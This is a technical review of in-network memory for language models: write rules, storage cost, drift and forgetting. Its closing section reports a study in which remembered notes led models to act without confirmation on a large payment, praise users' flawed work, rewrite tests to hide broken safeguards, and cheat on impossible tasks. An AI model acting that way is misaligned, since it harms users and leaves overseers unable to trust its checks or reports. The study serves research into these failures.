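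杨 (2026) reports in *记忆张量MemT 1.0发布并开源，长历史推理提速最高近4倍* that the October MemT models, Flash and Nano, averaged 50.6 and 47.0 across 11 memory benchmarks. The best earlier method with memory inside the model averaged about 38. Systems that retrieve text did about as well as MemT on average.

MemT's main advantage over keeping the whole history in the context is cost:

| | MemT-1.0 | Full history in the context |
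|---|---|---|
| Storage for a history of 256,000 tokens | 40 MiB | 5.06 GiB |
| Delay before the first token of an answer | 104 to 112 ms | 445 ms |

Overall, the model processed a request about 1.9 times as fast with a history of 128,000 tokens and 4 times as fast with 256,000.

MemT's storage saving over a key-value cache depends on the length of the history, because its state stays the same size while the cache grows with each token. The saving is about 130-fold at 256,000 tokens and about 66-fold at half that length. At the same rate, the two would be equal in size at around 2,000 tokens. A system that keeps the conversation as plain text needs far less storage than MemT, even with a search index, since 256,000 tokens of English take up about 1 MB at roughly four characters per token.

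Some text-retrieval systems still do better overall on tasks that need many detailed pieces of evidence from a very long history. A fixed-size state should struggle most on these tasks, because all the details have to share the same matrices. A text database keeps every sentence intact, but finding the right ones is difficult.

### How Delta N-gram writes

MemT spreads each memory over dense matrices, which makes it hard to tell what any one number represents. Wu's Delta N-gram, from the same month, is easier to inspect because every change is stored in a known row of a table. It writes to a patch Δ on top of the pretrained table T⁰ in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The memory needs no new reading mechanism, since the model already looks up 16 rows of this table for every token.

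New text arrives in blocks of up to 512 tokens, and the frozen model first runs over each block. Each pairing of a token with one of its 16 rows is a write event, so a full block produces 8,192 events. For each event, the writer receives the model's internal vector at that token, the average vector of the next four tokens, a summary of the whole block, and a label for the hash head. The next four tokens are included because the writer stores information under a short phrase, and what to store depends on what came after that phrase. The writer outputs a target v, a vector of 160 numbers, and a gate β between 0 and 1. The gate also depends on what the row's patch already holds and how often the row has changed.

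The write rule is the delta rule with a very simple key. If the key has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, then reading with it returns a single row, and writing with it changes only that row. Many events in a block can hit the same row, however, especially when they come from common phrases. The rule therefore averages them. For a row with n events in the block,

w = (1/n) Σ β

Δ ← (1 − w)Δ + (1/n) Σ βv

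Summing the events instead of averaging them would make the memory unstable, because each event computes its correction from the same old value and the row receives all the corrections at once. Suppose a phrase occurs 20 times in a block and each event has a gate of 0.25. The gates sum to 5, so the old content is multiplied by 1 − 5 = −4. If every target is 1 and the row holds 1.1, repeated writes produce 0.6, then 2.6, then −5.4. The error changes sign and quadruples each time. With averaging, w is 0.25 and the row moves from 1.1 to 1.075, a quarter of the way to the target.

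Averaging also guarantees that a row's patch never grows larger than the largest target written to it, and the memory ran through 35,000 consecutive writes without numerical failure. However, frequent phrases dilute important events, because the average counts every event on a row. If one event has a gate of 1 and 19 others on the same row have gates of 0, w is only 0.05.

An optional decay multiplies the patch Δ by a factor α once per block, so the table gradually returns to its pretrained values. The forget gates in most other designs pull the memory towards zero, which suits a memory that started empty but would erase pretrained knowledge here. In tests at an earlier stage of training, a decay with α = 0.99 improved predictions by another 0.006 to 0.007 nats per token immediately after writing. Wu found no clear benefit after 16 other articles, however, and left the decay out of the main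 version.

The writer has about 4 million parameters and learned from 100 million tokens of ordinary text and code. In training, the model predicts each block using the memory of earlier blocks, and the system then writes that block to memory. Training backpropagates the prediction error through the whole chain of writes but updates only the writer's parameters.

The plain writer processes new text with an empty patch, while the delta writer processes it with the current memory switched on. Using the current memory creates a feedback loop, because old content can influence what the model writes next.

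### What Delta N-gram remembers

Wu tested the memory on 64 news events from the second half of 2025, each covered by an earlier and a later report. The system wrote the earlier report to memory, followed by up to 16 unrelated articles. Wu then measured the NLL of the later report, given its first 128 tokens. To separate memory of the event from any general benefit of having a news report in memory, Wu repeated the test with an earlier report about a different event and with an empty memory. The table shows the results for the plain writer, in nats per token.

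| Unrelated articles written in between | Gain over empty memory | Gain over a report on another event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.068 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 0.066 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.013 |

A gain of 0.068 nats makes the correct next token about 7% more probable on average. Nearly two-thirds of this gain also appears when the memory holds a report on a different event, so most of it is general, perhaps because the memory helps with the style and stock phrases of news. The rest depends on the particular event and fades faster. After 16 articles, 55% of it remains, compared with 93% of the total gain.

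The specific part of the gain does seem to reflect what the model read. Some later reports open by restating the facts of the earlier one, so the memory could look useful when the model is only using cues from the opening. But the specific gain was still 0.020 among the 23 events where the opening didn't restate the facts.

More training of the same kind might not help much. Between 40 and 100 million training tokens, the total gain rose from 0.051 to 0.068, but the specific part did not clearly improve further.

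The specific gain can be misleading on its own, because it also grows when the other event's memory gets worse. In a small prototype, a learned decay rate made the memory forget almost everything except the latest block, and the specific gain rose by 20% even though predictions got worse. The delta writer also had a larger specific gain, at 0.032, but its total gain was only 0.052, so its memory was more specific to each event but less useful overall.

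An earlier prototype shows that forward-only writing can store facts that a model can repeat. Wu gave a frozen 0.6-billion-parameter model an empty hashed table and trained a writer on made-up facts and questions about them. In 16 test cases, the system wrote one fact, then a second, and then had to answer questions about both.

| Method | First fact, after the first write | First fact, after the second write | Second fact |
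|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-only writer | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gradient writes, lower learning rate | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Gradient writes, higher learning rate | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Both facts in the context | 16 | 16 | 14 |

With an empty memory, the model answered 2 of 16 questions. After gradient training on the second fact, its score on the first fell back to about that level, which is catastrophic forgetting within the memory table. The trained writer added the second fact without disturbing the first.

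But when the question used different wording, the score fell to 2 of 16, the same as with no memory, even though the question still named the right entity. After a chain of 16 writes, the model answered only 19 of 64 questions correctly, down from 46 when it was tested immediately after each relevant write. When a later text revised a fact, the model gave the new value in only 5 of 16 cases.

### Why it fails on questions about a conversation

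The full-size version, trained on raw text, did no better than an empty memory on LoCoMo. Wu used the delta writer to store each dialogue and then asked questions without showing the dialogue again. The score is F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 100.

| Condition | F1 |
|---|---|
| Own dialogue in memory | 0.44 |
| Another dialogue in memory | 0.44 |
| Empty memory | 0.44 |
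| Whole dialogue in the context | 56.79 |

The first three scores are identical because the model gave the same refusal to every question in all three conditions. The prompt told it to say that it had no information if it lacked the answer, and this instruction could have hidden a faint memory. Wu therefore measured the NLL of the correct answers. It was 0.015 nats lower with the right dialogue in memory than with the wrong one, so the state contained something about the dialogue. However, the correct answers were no more probable with the right dialogue in memory than with an empty memory.

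A likely explanation is that the writer stores content where only the same tokens can retrieve it. Suppose a dialogue contains "Maria adopted a greyhound". The writer can change the rows for "adopted a" to make "greyhound" more likely the next time those words appear. Training on raw text rewards this, and it helps the model predict a second news report that repeats phrases from the first. But the question "What kind of dog does Maria have?" doesn't contain "adopted a", so the model doesn't read those rows when processing it.

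The model produces the first word of its answer right after a fixed sequence of formatting tokens that ends every prompt. At that position it reads 16 memory rows, and Wu found that none of the 3.4 million writes made during the ten dialogues had gone to any of them. Stored content can still reach the answer if the model reads it at an earlier word of the question and attention carries it forward, but the writer had not been trained to store content for that route.

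The obstacle seems to be what the writer learned, rather than the table itself. The small prototype answered questions from a hashed table after training on questions. In Wu's previous work, gradient updates to the table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also taught the model to answer many questions about word forms, with the same frozen attention. A better objective may still not be enough, because the prototype failed on reworded questions.

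MemT's post-training trains the model to answer from memory as if the history were in view. Wu's writer had no such stage, which might be what it was missing, and Wu plans to borrow the full-history teacher. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training, because MemT also has learned keys, separate attention for reading the memory, at least 100 times as many trained parameters, and 340 times as much training text. If the 10.7-point gain from post-training refers to the same benchmarks as the published averages, MemT would still score around 36 to 40 without it. That would make the separate memory attention at least as important as the teacher. Training Wu's writer with the full-history teacher would help to show how much the teacher matters.

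### One state per user

All of these designs store what they learn about a user separately from the shared weights, so an operator can keep one state per user. The states vary in size, and the last row gives the size of plain text for comparison, at about four characters per token.

| Memory | Size of one state | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| *LiveMem* on Qwen3-4B | 75 MB | None |
| MemT-1.0 | 42 MB (40 MiB) | None |
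| Delta N-gram | 78 to 145 MB for 13,000 to 25,000 tokens | With each new phrase |
| Plain text | 0.05 to 0.1 MB for 13,000 to 25,000 tokens | With each token |

Storing a 42 MB state for each of a million users takes 42 terabytes. That is affordable on disk, but the system has to load each user's state into fast memory whenever they return. Delta N-gram uses about 6 kilobytes per token, over a thousand times as much as the text. Wu has not compressed the rows, which use 32 bits per number. Because the patch consists of separate rows, the user's own device could also store it and send it with each request.

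Giving each user a separate memory state limits the damage from a bad write, since users can change only their own memory. Merging patches from many users would remove this protection and could expose private information or spread deliberately planted content. Wu's method also doesn't write the model's own answers to memory by default, because a stored error could reinforce itself across all of a user's later conversations.

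#### Undoing a write

An operator can always clear the whole patch, but the plain writer also allows them to remove only selected rows. The writer's targets don't depend on the memory, and each gate depends only on its own row, so writes to one row never affect another. Setting any group of rows to zero therefore gives the same patch as if the system had never written to them.

This doesn't by itself delete a document, because one row may contain traces of several. To remove a document exactly, an operator would have to rebuild the rows that document was written to, using the remaining texts. All other rows could stay as they are with the plain writer, but with the delta writer the document may have influenced how the model processed everything that came later, so the operator would have to repeat every later write.

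To resume writing from a saved state, the file needs the number of earlier writes to each row and the clock value as well as the rows themselves, because the gate uses the write counts and the decay uses the clock. The rows alone are enough for answering questions, but the memory would develop differently if writing resumed from them.

#### Moving to another model

A memory state is meaningful only with the network that wrote it, and even a modest change to the backbone can make the state much less useful. Wu trained a writer for the base version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it with the post-trained version of the same model. The gain over an empty memory was 0.0066 nats, compared with 0.0363 for a writer trained on the post-trained version. This experiment transferred the writer rather than a stored state, but both depend on how the backbone reads the table.

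Wu proposes that each saved file record the versions of the backbone, tokenizer and writer, along with the addressing scheme, write rule and decay, so that a system can reject an incompatible state. *LatentPort* tries to transfer a state directly from a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters to one with 9 billion, without the larger model rereading the text. The two models' complete states are the same size, 186 MB after about 4,000 tokens, but that doesn't mean the numbers in them have the same function.

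The safer route is to keep the original conversations and have the new model write them to memory again. This is fairly quick, taking about 12 seconds for a 23,000-token dialogue in Wu's tests. But a provider who wants memories to survive the next model update then has to store the text as well, including text the user might have expected to disappear once the model had absorbed it.

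## Does writing only to memory leave the rest of the model intact?

Writing only to a memory table leaves every other weight unchanged. The model can still respond differently to unrelated text, because later blocks process whatever the changed rows add to the running vector. How much its responses change depends largely on how often it reads those rows when processing other text.

### Two measures of drift

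Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, runs the same texts through a model before and after an update and compares the internal vectors at one layer and token position. If h(x) is the vector for text x before the update and h′(x) the vector afterwards, then

drift = √( Σ ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖² / Σ ‖h(x)‖² )

where both sums run over all the test texts. For a single text whose vector moves from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the difference has length 1.41 and the original has length 5, so the drift is 28%.

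Wu uses this formula to measure two kinds of drift. General-input drift is the change from the original model on maths and programming problems not used in any of the updates. Learned-task drift is the change on held-out inputs from a task the model has already learned. It is measured from the moment the model finished learning that task, because most of the change from the original model would be the learning itself.

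Both measures record how far the vectors move, which doesn't establish a loss of ability, because some movements leave the answer unchanged and others improve it. In Wu's experiments, the method with the largest drift on maths inputs also had the largest fall in NLL on the reference solutions, which is an improvement. But the same model solved only 32 of 128 problems, down from 71, partly because many more of its outputs lacked a readable final answer.

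### Choosing which rows to train

Berges and colleagues hoped that sparse updates to a memory layer would reduce forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a table of a million rows with learned keys. They used gradient descent to update only the rows that the model read unusually often while processing the new text.

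To find those rows they borrowed TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to pick out words that are common in one document and rare elsewhere. The score of row i is

score(i) = ( c(i) / Σⱼ c(j) ) × log( (N + 1) / (n(i) + 1) )

where c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads row i, N is the number of background batches taken from ordinary web text (1,000 in the main experiments), and n(i) is the number of those that read row i at least once. Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads. A row with 50 of them that also appears in 900 background batches scores 0.0005. A row with only 20 reads that appears in 9 background batches scores 0.0092, so it is far more likely to be among the 500 rows that training changes.

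Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts one after another and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated factual questions. Its F1 score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. The model also learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods.

This result depended on which rows of the memory table the researchers trained. When they trained every row that a batch read, the model learned about as much but forgot more. Ranking rows by raw counts also increased forgetting, probably because some heavily used rows help with grammar or general knowledge. A single fact seems to need few rows. All the paraphrases of a fact and the question about it typically shared 100 to 500 rows, and for some facts changing 25 rows was enough to get the answer right.

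Part of the memory's advantage came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the memory and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, for the other methods. When every method used AdamW, the memory still forgot less than the others. When every method used plain gradient descent, LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot less than they had with AdamW, but also learned less. The ranking of the methods therefore seems sound, though the 11% figure depends on a favourable choice of optimizer. The tests of learning covered only facts.

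Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, tried the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which originally had no memory. They added memory tables to three layers, trained the tables on general assistant responses, and then trained selected rows on four-option medical exam questions. They measured forgetting with WikiText perplexity and TriviaQA accuracy.

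| Method | Medical questions (%) | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Memory beside the feed-forward network | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Memory in place of the feed-forward network | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

The memory beside the feed-forward network caused almost no forgetting, but its medical gain was only about half of LoRA's. Gupta and colleagues did not compare forgetting at equal gains, and LoRA might also have forgotten less if training had stopped at the same 2.5-point gain. When training could also adjust the strength of the memory's output, the medical gain rose to 3.4 points and the loss on TriviaQA grew from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Sparse memory therefore still has the usual trade-off between stability and plasticity, although Lin and colleagues found that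 it balanced the two better than LoRA across a wide range of settings.

Limiting how many rows each update can change doesn't limit how many change over the whole run. Gupta and colleagues changed at most 512 of the 16,384 rows in a layer, or about 3%, at each training step, but they trained for more than 11,000 steps, and the rows could differ every time. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also adds memory to pretrained models and reports minimal forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning severely damaged GSM8K performance.

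### Editing facts in a hashed table

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, replace facts in the hashed table of LongCat-Flash-Lite, using its predictable addressing to estimate how widely each change will spread. Their method does the following:

1. It has the model write four rewordings of the fact.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a vector which, added to the memory's output at the end of the subject's name, makes the model predict the new fact in every wording.
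3. It calculates changes to the n-gram vectors that come close to producing this addition, by minimising ‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖².

In the last step, A records which wordings use which n-grams, B contains the desired additions, and the rows uⱼ of U are the changes to the n-grams' vectors. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short and frequent n-grams, because unrelated texts are more likely to contain them. The editor stores each change under the exact n-gram, so editing one n-gram does not change another that shares its row in the pretrained table.

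After 2,000 edits from the CounterFact benchmark, the model rated the new fact as more likely than the old one for 99.5% of the original wordings and 97.0% of unseen ones. Its score on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8 to 85.2. After 5,000 edits, its average score on six general tests was still above 96% of the original level. The largest decline was on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each test had only 100 examples, so the small changes on the others are hard to interpret.

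These averages hide some losses. On a second benchmark, ZsRE, about one in eight originally correct answers to unrelated questions became wrong after 2,000 edits. Over 92% of new errors on unrelated questions occurred where the model read a changed n-gram, as expected from the addressing rule. MoEEdit, which changes the weights of feed-forward experts, protected unrelated answers better on ZsRE, where it turned 2.3% of them from correct to wrong, compared with 5.3% for the memory edits. On CounterFact, however, its score on unrelated facts dropped to 63.5.

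Cai and colleagues also trained the memory directly, without their three-step method. When they changed the memory entries only for n-grams at the end of the subject's name, the score on unrelated CounterFact facts was 85.2. When they changed the entries for n-grams at every token of the prompt, it was 66.6. The second version also wrote to the hashed rows themselves, so collisions may explain part of the lower score. Even so, changing the entries for the ordinary words around a fact seems risky.

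### Seven tasks and three places to write

Wu compared memory updates with LoRA over a longer sequence of training. The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 48 layers and reads its hashed table at layer 2. It learned to produce inflected word forms in seven languages, one after another, from 5,000 examples each. The test words did not appear in training. Wu compared three methods, all using gradients:

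- **Table only** trains the rows that the current task's text reads and freezes everything else.
- **Shared LoRA** trains a single LoRA throughout all seven tasks.
- **Merged LoRA** trains a new LoRA for each task and then adds it permanently to the backbone.

In the results below, Wu measured drift at the last token of the prompt, just before the output layer.

| Measure | Table only | Merged LoRA | Shared LoRA |
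|---|---|---|---|
| General-input drift, maths | 26% | 64% | 97% |
| General-input drift, code | 15% | 35% | 39% |
| Learned-task drift, average | 39% | 30% | 38% |
| Rise in NLL on earlier tasks, average | 0.305 | 0.157 | 0.300 |
| Correct word forms, all seven tasks | 56.9% | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Maths problems solved (originally 71 of 128) | 68 | 94 | 32 |
| Programming problems solved (originally 51 of 64) | 55 | 55 | 52 |

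The table had the smallest effect on general inputs. A few problems accounted for a disproportionate share of its 26% drift on maths, as the median problem drifted by 13% and the most affected 5% by more than 58%. Merged LoRA solved more maths problems than the original model, largely because more of its outputs had a readable final answer.

The drift from table updates also stopped growing. On maths inputs, it was 25% after the first task and stayed between 21% and 26% afterwards. With shared LoRA it rose from 46% to 97%, and with merged LoRA it peaked at 76% after the fifth task before falling to 64%. The table kept changing, but later changes largely reversed earlier ones. The squared drift would equal the sum of the squared changes if each task had moved the vectors at right angles to all previous movements. The actual squared drift was 15% of that sum for the table, 41% for merged LoRA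 and 56% for shared LoRA.

However, table updates led to weaker learning and more interference between tasks. After training on Northern Sami, the model with table updates answered 13 of 64 test items correctly, compared with 31 or 32 for the LoRA versions. Its learned-task drift and its rise in NLL on earlier tasks were about as large as with shared LoRA. Tasks shared few rows, but these included the ones for the prompt format, which the model reads for every example. Each new task rewrote these rows, so the model then read the new values when processing inputs from earlier tasks.

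The two methods used equal amounts of data and training steps, but they differed in number of parameters and in how much they learned. Each task trained 8 to 24 million parameters in the table, while the LoRA contained 2.79 billion, of which 80 million acted on any one token. Learning less could itself reduce drift. The original model already answered 10 of the 64 Sami items correctly, so table training added only three correct answers, with a maths drift of 25%, while LoRA added at least 21, with a drift of 45%. Armenian is better evidence for the table, which reached 61 of 64, compared with 63 or 64 for LoRA, without general-input drift rising above its earlier level.

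Wu also ran the sequence on Llama-3-8B with a new, empty table. General-input drift was 5% on maths and 7% on code, compared with 69% and 32% for shared LoRA. An empty table probably disturbs the model less because the model has never relied on its contents. Merged LoRA again forgot least, but it trained on the full data for each task, while the other two methods had 1,024 examples.

### A chain of 35,000 writes

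Wu then repeated the seven tasks with Delta N-gram, which writes to a patch without gradients. Each of the 35,000 training examples produced one write, and Wu did not clear the memory between tasks. The writer had never trained on this kind of task. The last column gives the earlier results from training the table with gradients.

| Measure | Plain writer | Delta writer | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
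| Correct answers after all seven tasks (of 448) | 125 | 129 | 255 |
| Later change in accuracy on the first six tasks (points) | −0.3 | −0.5 | −7.3 |
| Learned-task drift, average | 17.9% | 17.5% | 39.2% |
| General-input drift, maths | 41.8% | 40.2% | 26.4% |
| General-input drift, code | 23.8% | 22.5% | 15.1% |

Later writes did almost no damage to performance on earlier tasks, but the model had learned little from those tasks to begin with. Wu tested each task just before and just after writing its examples to memory, and the writes lowered the total number of correct answers by 12 with the plain writer and by 7 with the delta writer. The model correctly answered only 23% to 25% of the exact questions from examples it had already stored. The low learned-task drift is therefore weak evidence of retention.

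General-input drift averaged 32.8% over maths and code with the plain writer, compared with 20.8% with gradient training. Most of the change in the early layers on maths inputs came from eight rows. Every training example contained "Input:" followed by a line break, and every maths prompt ended with "Solution:" and a line break. A two-token lookup at the line break uses only the colon and the break, so both texts selected the same row in each of the eight two-token heads. Each of these rows received all 35,000 writes. By the end, the plain writer's changes to them were 4 to 10 times as large as the pretrained rows.

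Wu set the changes in these eight rows to zero and tested the maths inputs again. The results for the plain writer after all seven tasks were:

| Measure on maths inputs | With the eight changes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Drift at layer 2 | 188% | 2.9% |
| Drift before the output layer | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| NLL of the reference solutions | 0.846 | 0.902 |

Removing eight changes eliminated over 98% of the drift at layer 2, along with nearly all the improvement in NLL over the empty-memory value of 0.904. The rows that caused most of this drift were therefore also helping the model predict maths solutions. Removing all drift as if it were damage would remove this benefit too.

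On programming problems, by contrast, drift was only 1% to 3% at layer 2 but reached 24% before the output layer, because attention carried information forward from earlier tokens that had read changed memory rows.

### Row overlap times displacement

The eight rows had so much effect because the writer changed them greatly and every maths prompt read them. Wu derives a bound that combines these two factors:

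D² ≤ C Σⱼ mⱼ ‖ΔTⱼ‖²

D² is the average squared distance that the internal vectors move on a set of test texts. The overlap mⱼ is the average number of times a test text reads row j, and the displacement ‖ΔTⱼ‖ is how far that row has moved. C depends on the frozen network. A row that moves by 5 units contributes 25 to the sum if every test text reads it once, but only 0.025 if one text in a thousand does. A write rule can't change the overlap, which depends on the text and the addressing, but it can limit the displacement.

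The two kinds of drift can diverge because they depend on displacement from different starting points. General-input drift depends on how far a row has moved from its pretrained value, so the whole patch counts, while learned-task drift depends on how far the row has moved since the model finished the task. With the plain writer, the eight formatting rows moved far during the first task, but their combined patch changed by only 8.8% from the end of that task to the end of the seventh. They therefore added a lot to general-input drift and little to later learned-task drift.

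Cai and colleagues prove a similar bound for the memory's output, using the probability that the model reads each n-gram when processing an unrelated text. This is why they penalise changes to common n-grams. Wu's bound extends through the rest of the network, but it requires extra conditions. These may fail in a mixture of experts, where a tiny change can send a token to a different expert and make the output shift abruptly. Wu's bound is more useful for finding the rows that matter than for guaranteeing a particular limit on drift. Neither bound directly limits changes in the model's answers.

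#### Capping the rows

Wu proposes a limit on each row's patch relative to the size of the pretrained row:

Δⱼ ← Δⱼ · min( 1, c‖Tⱼ⁰‖ / (‖Δⱼ‖ + ε) )

Here c is a fixed limit and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With c = 1, a patch ten times as large as its row would shrink to the row's size, and a patch smaller than its row would stay the same. Wu has not tested the cap, so it is unclear whether any value of c would control the drift while preserving a useful part of the gain.

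The timing of the cap also matters. Suppose a row starts at 0, each write moves it halfway to its target, and the targets are 4 and then −2. Without a cap, the row goes to 2 and then back to 0. If the cap limits it to 1 after every write, it goes to 1 and then to −0.5. Capping the finished memory would leave it at 0, so an operator would have to repeat the writes to test a cap that acts during writing.

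A cap also doesn't limit how many changed rows one text reads, so many small changes could still add up. A larger hash table would reduce collisions between different n-grams, but a colon followed by a line break would still map to the same rows in every text. Wu suggests giving the most frequently written rows several slots and choosing between them by context. Another option is to freeze the formatting rows.

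TheEngramEdit penalty is the closest thing to a cap that has been tested. Removing it lowered the combined score for new and unrelated facts only slightly, from 93.9 to 93.4 on CounterFact and from 76.4 to 75.7 on ZsRE. But *EngramEdit* edits n-grams only at the end of a name and leaves formatting rows alone, so this result is weak evidence of how much a cap would help Wu's writer. Choosing carefully where to write may matter more than limiting the size of each change.

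### How far the evidence goes

Several research groups have found that changing selected memory rows causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, whether the memory uses learned keys or hashing. The evidence that drift levels off is much narrower. It comes from a single author, Wu, and mainly from one model, with one order of tasks and one training run per method. Wu's two studies also use the same seven tasks, so the second doesn't test the finding on new ones.

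The tasks also share a prompt format, which may have made the drift level off sooner. The first task had already changed the most widely used rows, and later tasks mostly rewrote them. A deployed model would also process emails, spreadsheets and code, each with its own common phrases and punctuation. Each new format could change another group of widely used rows and raise general-input drift again, and seven tasks are too few to rule this out. The studies measured forgetting mainly through facts, language, maths and code, which leaves open whether a model would still follow instructions or refuse harmful requests as before.

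### Do skills require changes to the weights?

Wu argues that a deployed model should write new knowledge only to its memory table. Updates may never stop, so even a small disturbance that grows with each update will eventually damage the backbone. Interference inside the table is easier to manage because an operator can inspect and restore individual rows.

The opposing view is that a memory can store facts and solutions, but the weights have to change for a model to get better at new problems. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) provides evidence for this using puzzles where the solver must infer a rule for transforming a grid. The same puzzles return with new inputs, and each wrong answer or extra demonstration uses part of a budget. After 200 rounds, the researchers froze each system and measured how much of the budget its learning saved.

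On puzzles it had seen before, Qwen3.5-9B saved 65% by storing and reusing programs and 57% by training a LoRA. On new puzzles, stored programs saved only 3%, indistinguishable from zero, while the LoRA saved 29%. The LoRA was trained to imitate a stronger model, but that model's help alone doesn't explain the difference, because notes it wrote gave little or no benefit on new puzzles.

However, the memories in this experiment were text and programs outside the network. Trained rows inside the network might generalise better, and Wu's word-form tasks suggest that they can. Before learning Gulf Arabic, the model answered 5 or 6 of 64 items correctly. Training the table raised this to 42, compared with 51 or 52 for LoRA. The tested words were not in the training data, so the table must have stored more than a list of answers. Word endings often depend on short sequences of letters, which suits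 a table addressed by n-grams, so the result may not carry over to grid puzzles. A direct test would train a memory table on *Continual-ARC*.

Changing the weights can also cause less forgetting than it did in the experiments above. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), retention of the first task, measured after five later updates, rose from 19.3% to 84.8% when the model practised earlier material alongside each new task. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) keeps new skills in separate weights. It trains a new LoRA at each stage, freezes it, and uses a separate memory to choose which one to run. This protects the stored skills, although the model can still fail to select the right one. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) teaches models twenty facts in sequence and finds that training on varied examples helps them use a new fact on unseen questions more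 than repetition does.

A compromise is to use memory first and change the weights only occasionally. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends trying out new experience in external memory and moving only repeatedly verified patterns into the weights. Wu similarly proposes fast writes to the table and occasional offline updates to the backbone, with merged LoRA as a candidate method for the offline updates. These updates would need careful testing, since the model with merged LoRA solved ten programming problems that the original model had failed but failed six that the original had solved.

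## How does accumulated memory change what a model does?

A model's behaviour can change even when it keeps all its abilities. It may stop asking before it deletes a file, agree more readily with its user, or carry out requests it used to refuse. Nearly all the evidence on such changes comes from models that read stored notes and conversations as text in the prompt, or from new versions of deployed models. Very little comes from models with memory tables inside the network. Most studies of text memory are still useful here because the network's weights stay fixed, so any difference between the same model with and without memory must come from the memory.

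### Harm from harmless sessions

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested whether memories of harmless sessions can cause harm later. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each experiment had three steps:

1. The model completes a scripted, harmless session with a user and writes a note for future sessions.
2. A new session starts. The prompt contains the note, the full transcript of the first session, or no memory.
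3. The model receives a task to which the earlier session doesn't apply.

The right action in step 3 is the same with or without memory, so the comparison shows how much harm the memory adds.

#### Skipping confirmation

In the first experiment, the model did a small coding task, such as deleting a to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking. It then faced 200 simulated situations with far more at stake, half in coding and half in everyday life. In each one, inspecting the details revealed a reason to check with the user first. In every condition, the model had instructions to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

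In one case, the user asked the model to apply settings that would have sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten trials, but with a note saying that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", it went ahead in all ten. Across the 200 situations, notes raised its rate of unsafe actions from 0.5% to 80%. The rate was as high in everyday situations as in coding, although the original chores were all coding tasks.

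In another 100 situations, the model could run an optional safety check without asking anyone. Users had only told it that it could skip asking questions, but with notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted without the check in about two-thirds of cases or more. A user's remark that the model should "prioritize speed here" had a similar effect, even though it didn't mention confirmation.

#### Judging a user's work

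In the second experiment, a user first described a painful event, such as failing an exam, and asked for kindness. The model later reviewed work that the user presented as their own. With notes from such sessions, Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29.3% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22.0%. When it compared the user's poem with a better one, it preferred the user's poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. This preference rose by 26 to 35 percentage points in all five Claude models.

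Other users complained that lenient feedback had let their errors through. Notes from these sessions had the opposite effect, raising the share of sound arguments in which Claude Opus 4.7 asserted flaws from about 1% to 60%. Someone who wants strict feedback on one piece of work may well want it on the next, so one could defend the notes themselves, but a strict reviewer should still recognize a valid argument.

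#### Hiding broken safeguards

In the third experiment, the models repaired outdated software tests. The code was correct and read-only, but the test still expected the old behaviour, so changing the test was the right repair. After ten such sessions, the models faced 50 cases where the test was correct and the read-only code contained a broken safeguard. They should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 instead hid the defect in 78% of trials, up from 11%, and GPT-5.6 did so in 96%, up from 36%.

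One of the broken safeguards gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. The Claude models hid this defect in 33 of 60 trials with notes and in none of the 15 trials without them. In 30 of the 33, the changed test required that an unknown role be able to delete data, so anyone who later fixed the code would see the test fail. After one repair session instead of ten, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 hid more than half of the defects.

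The researchers also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. Notes raised the cheating rate of Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, it rose only from 18% to 19%.

These rates count runs that reached the 300-message limit as not cheating, and memory changed how many runs finished. Among finished runs, the cheating rate rose from 60% to 95% for Opus 4.8 and from 22% to 34% for Fable 5, so the strongest model may be less resistant than the first figures suggest. Neither count is ideal, because cheating can be the reason a run finishes.

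### Errors in writing and errors in acting

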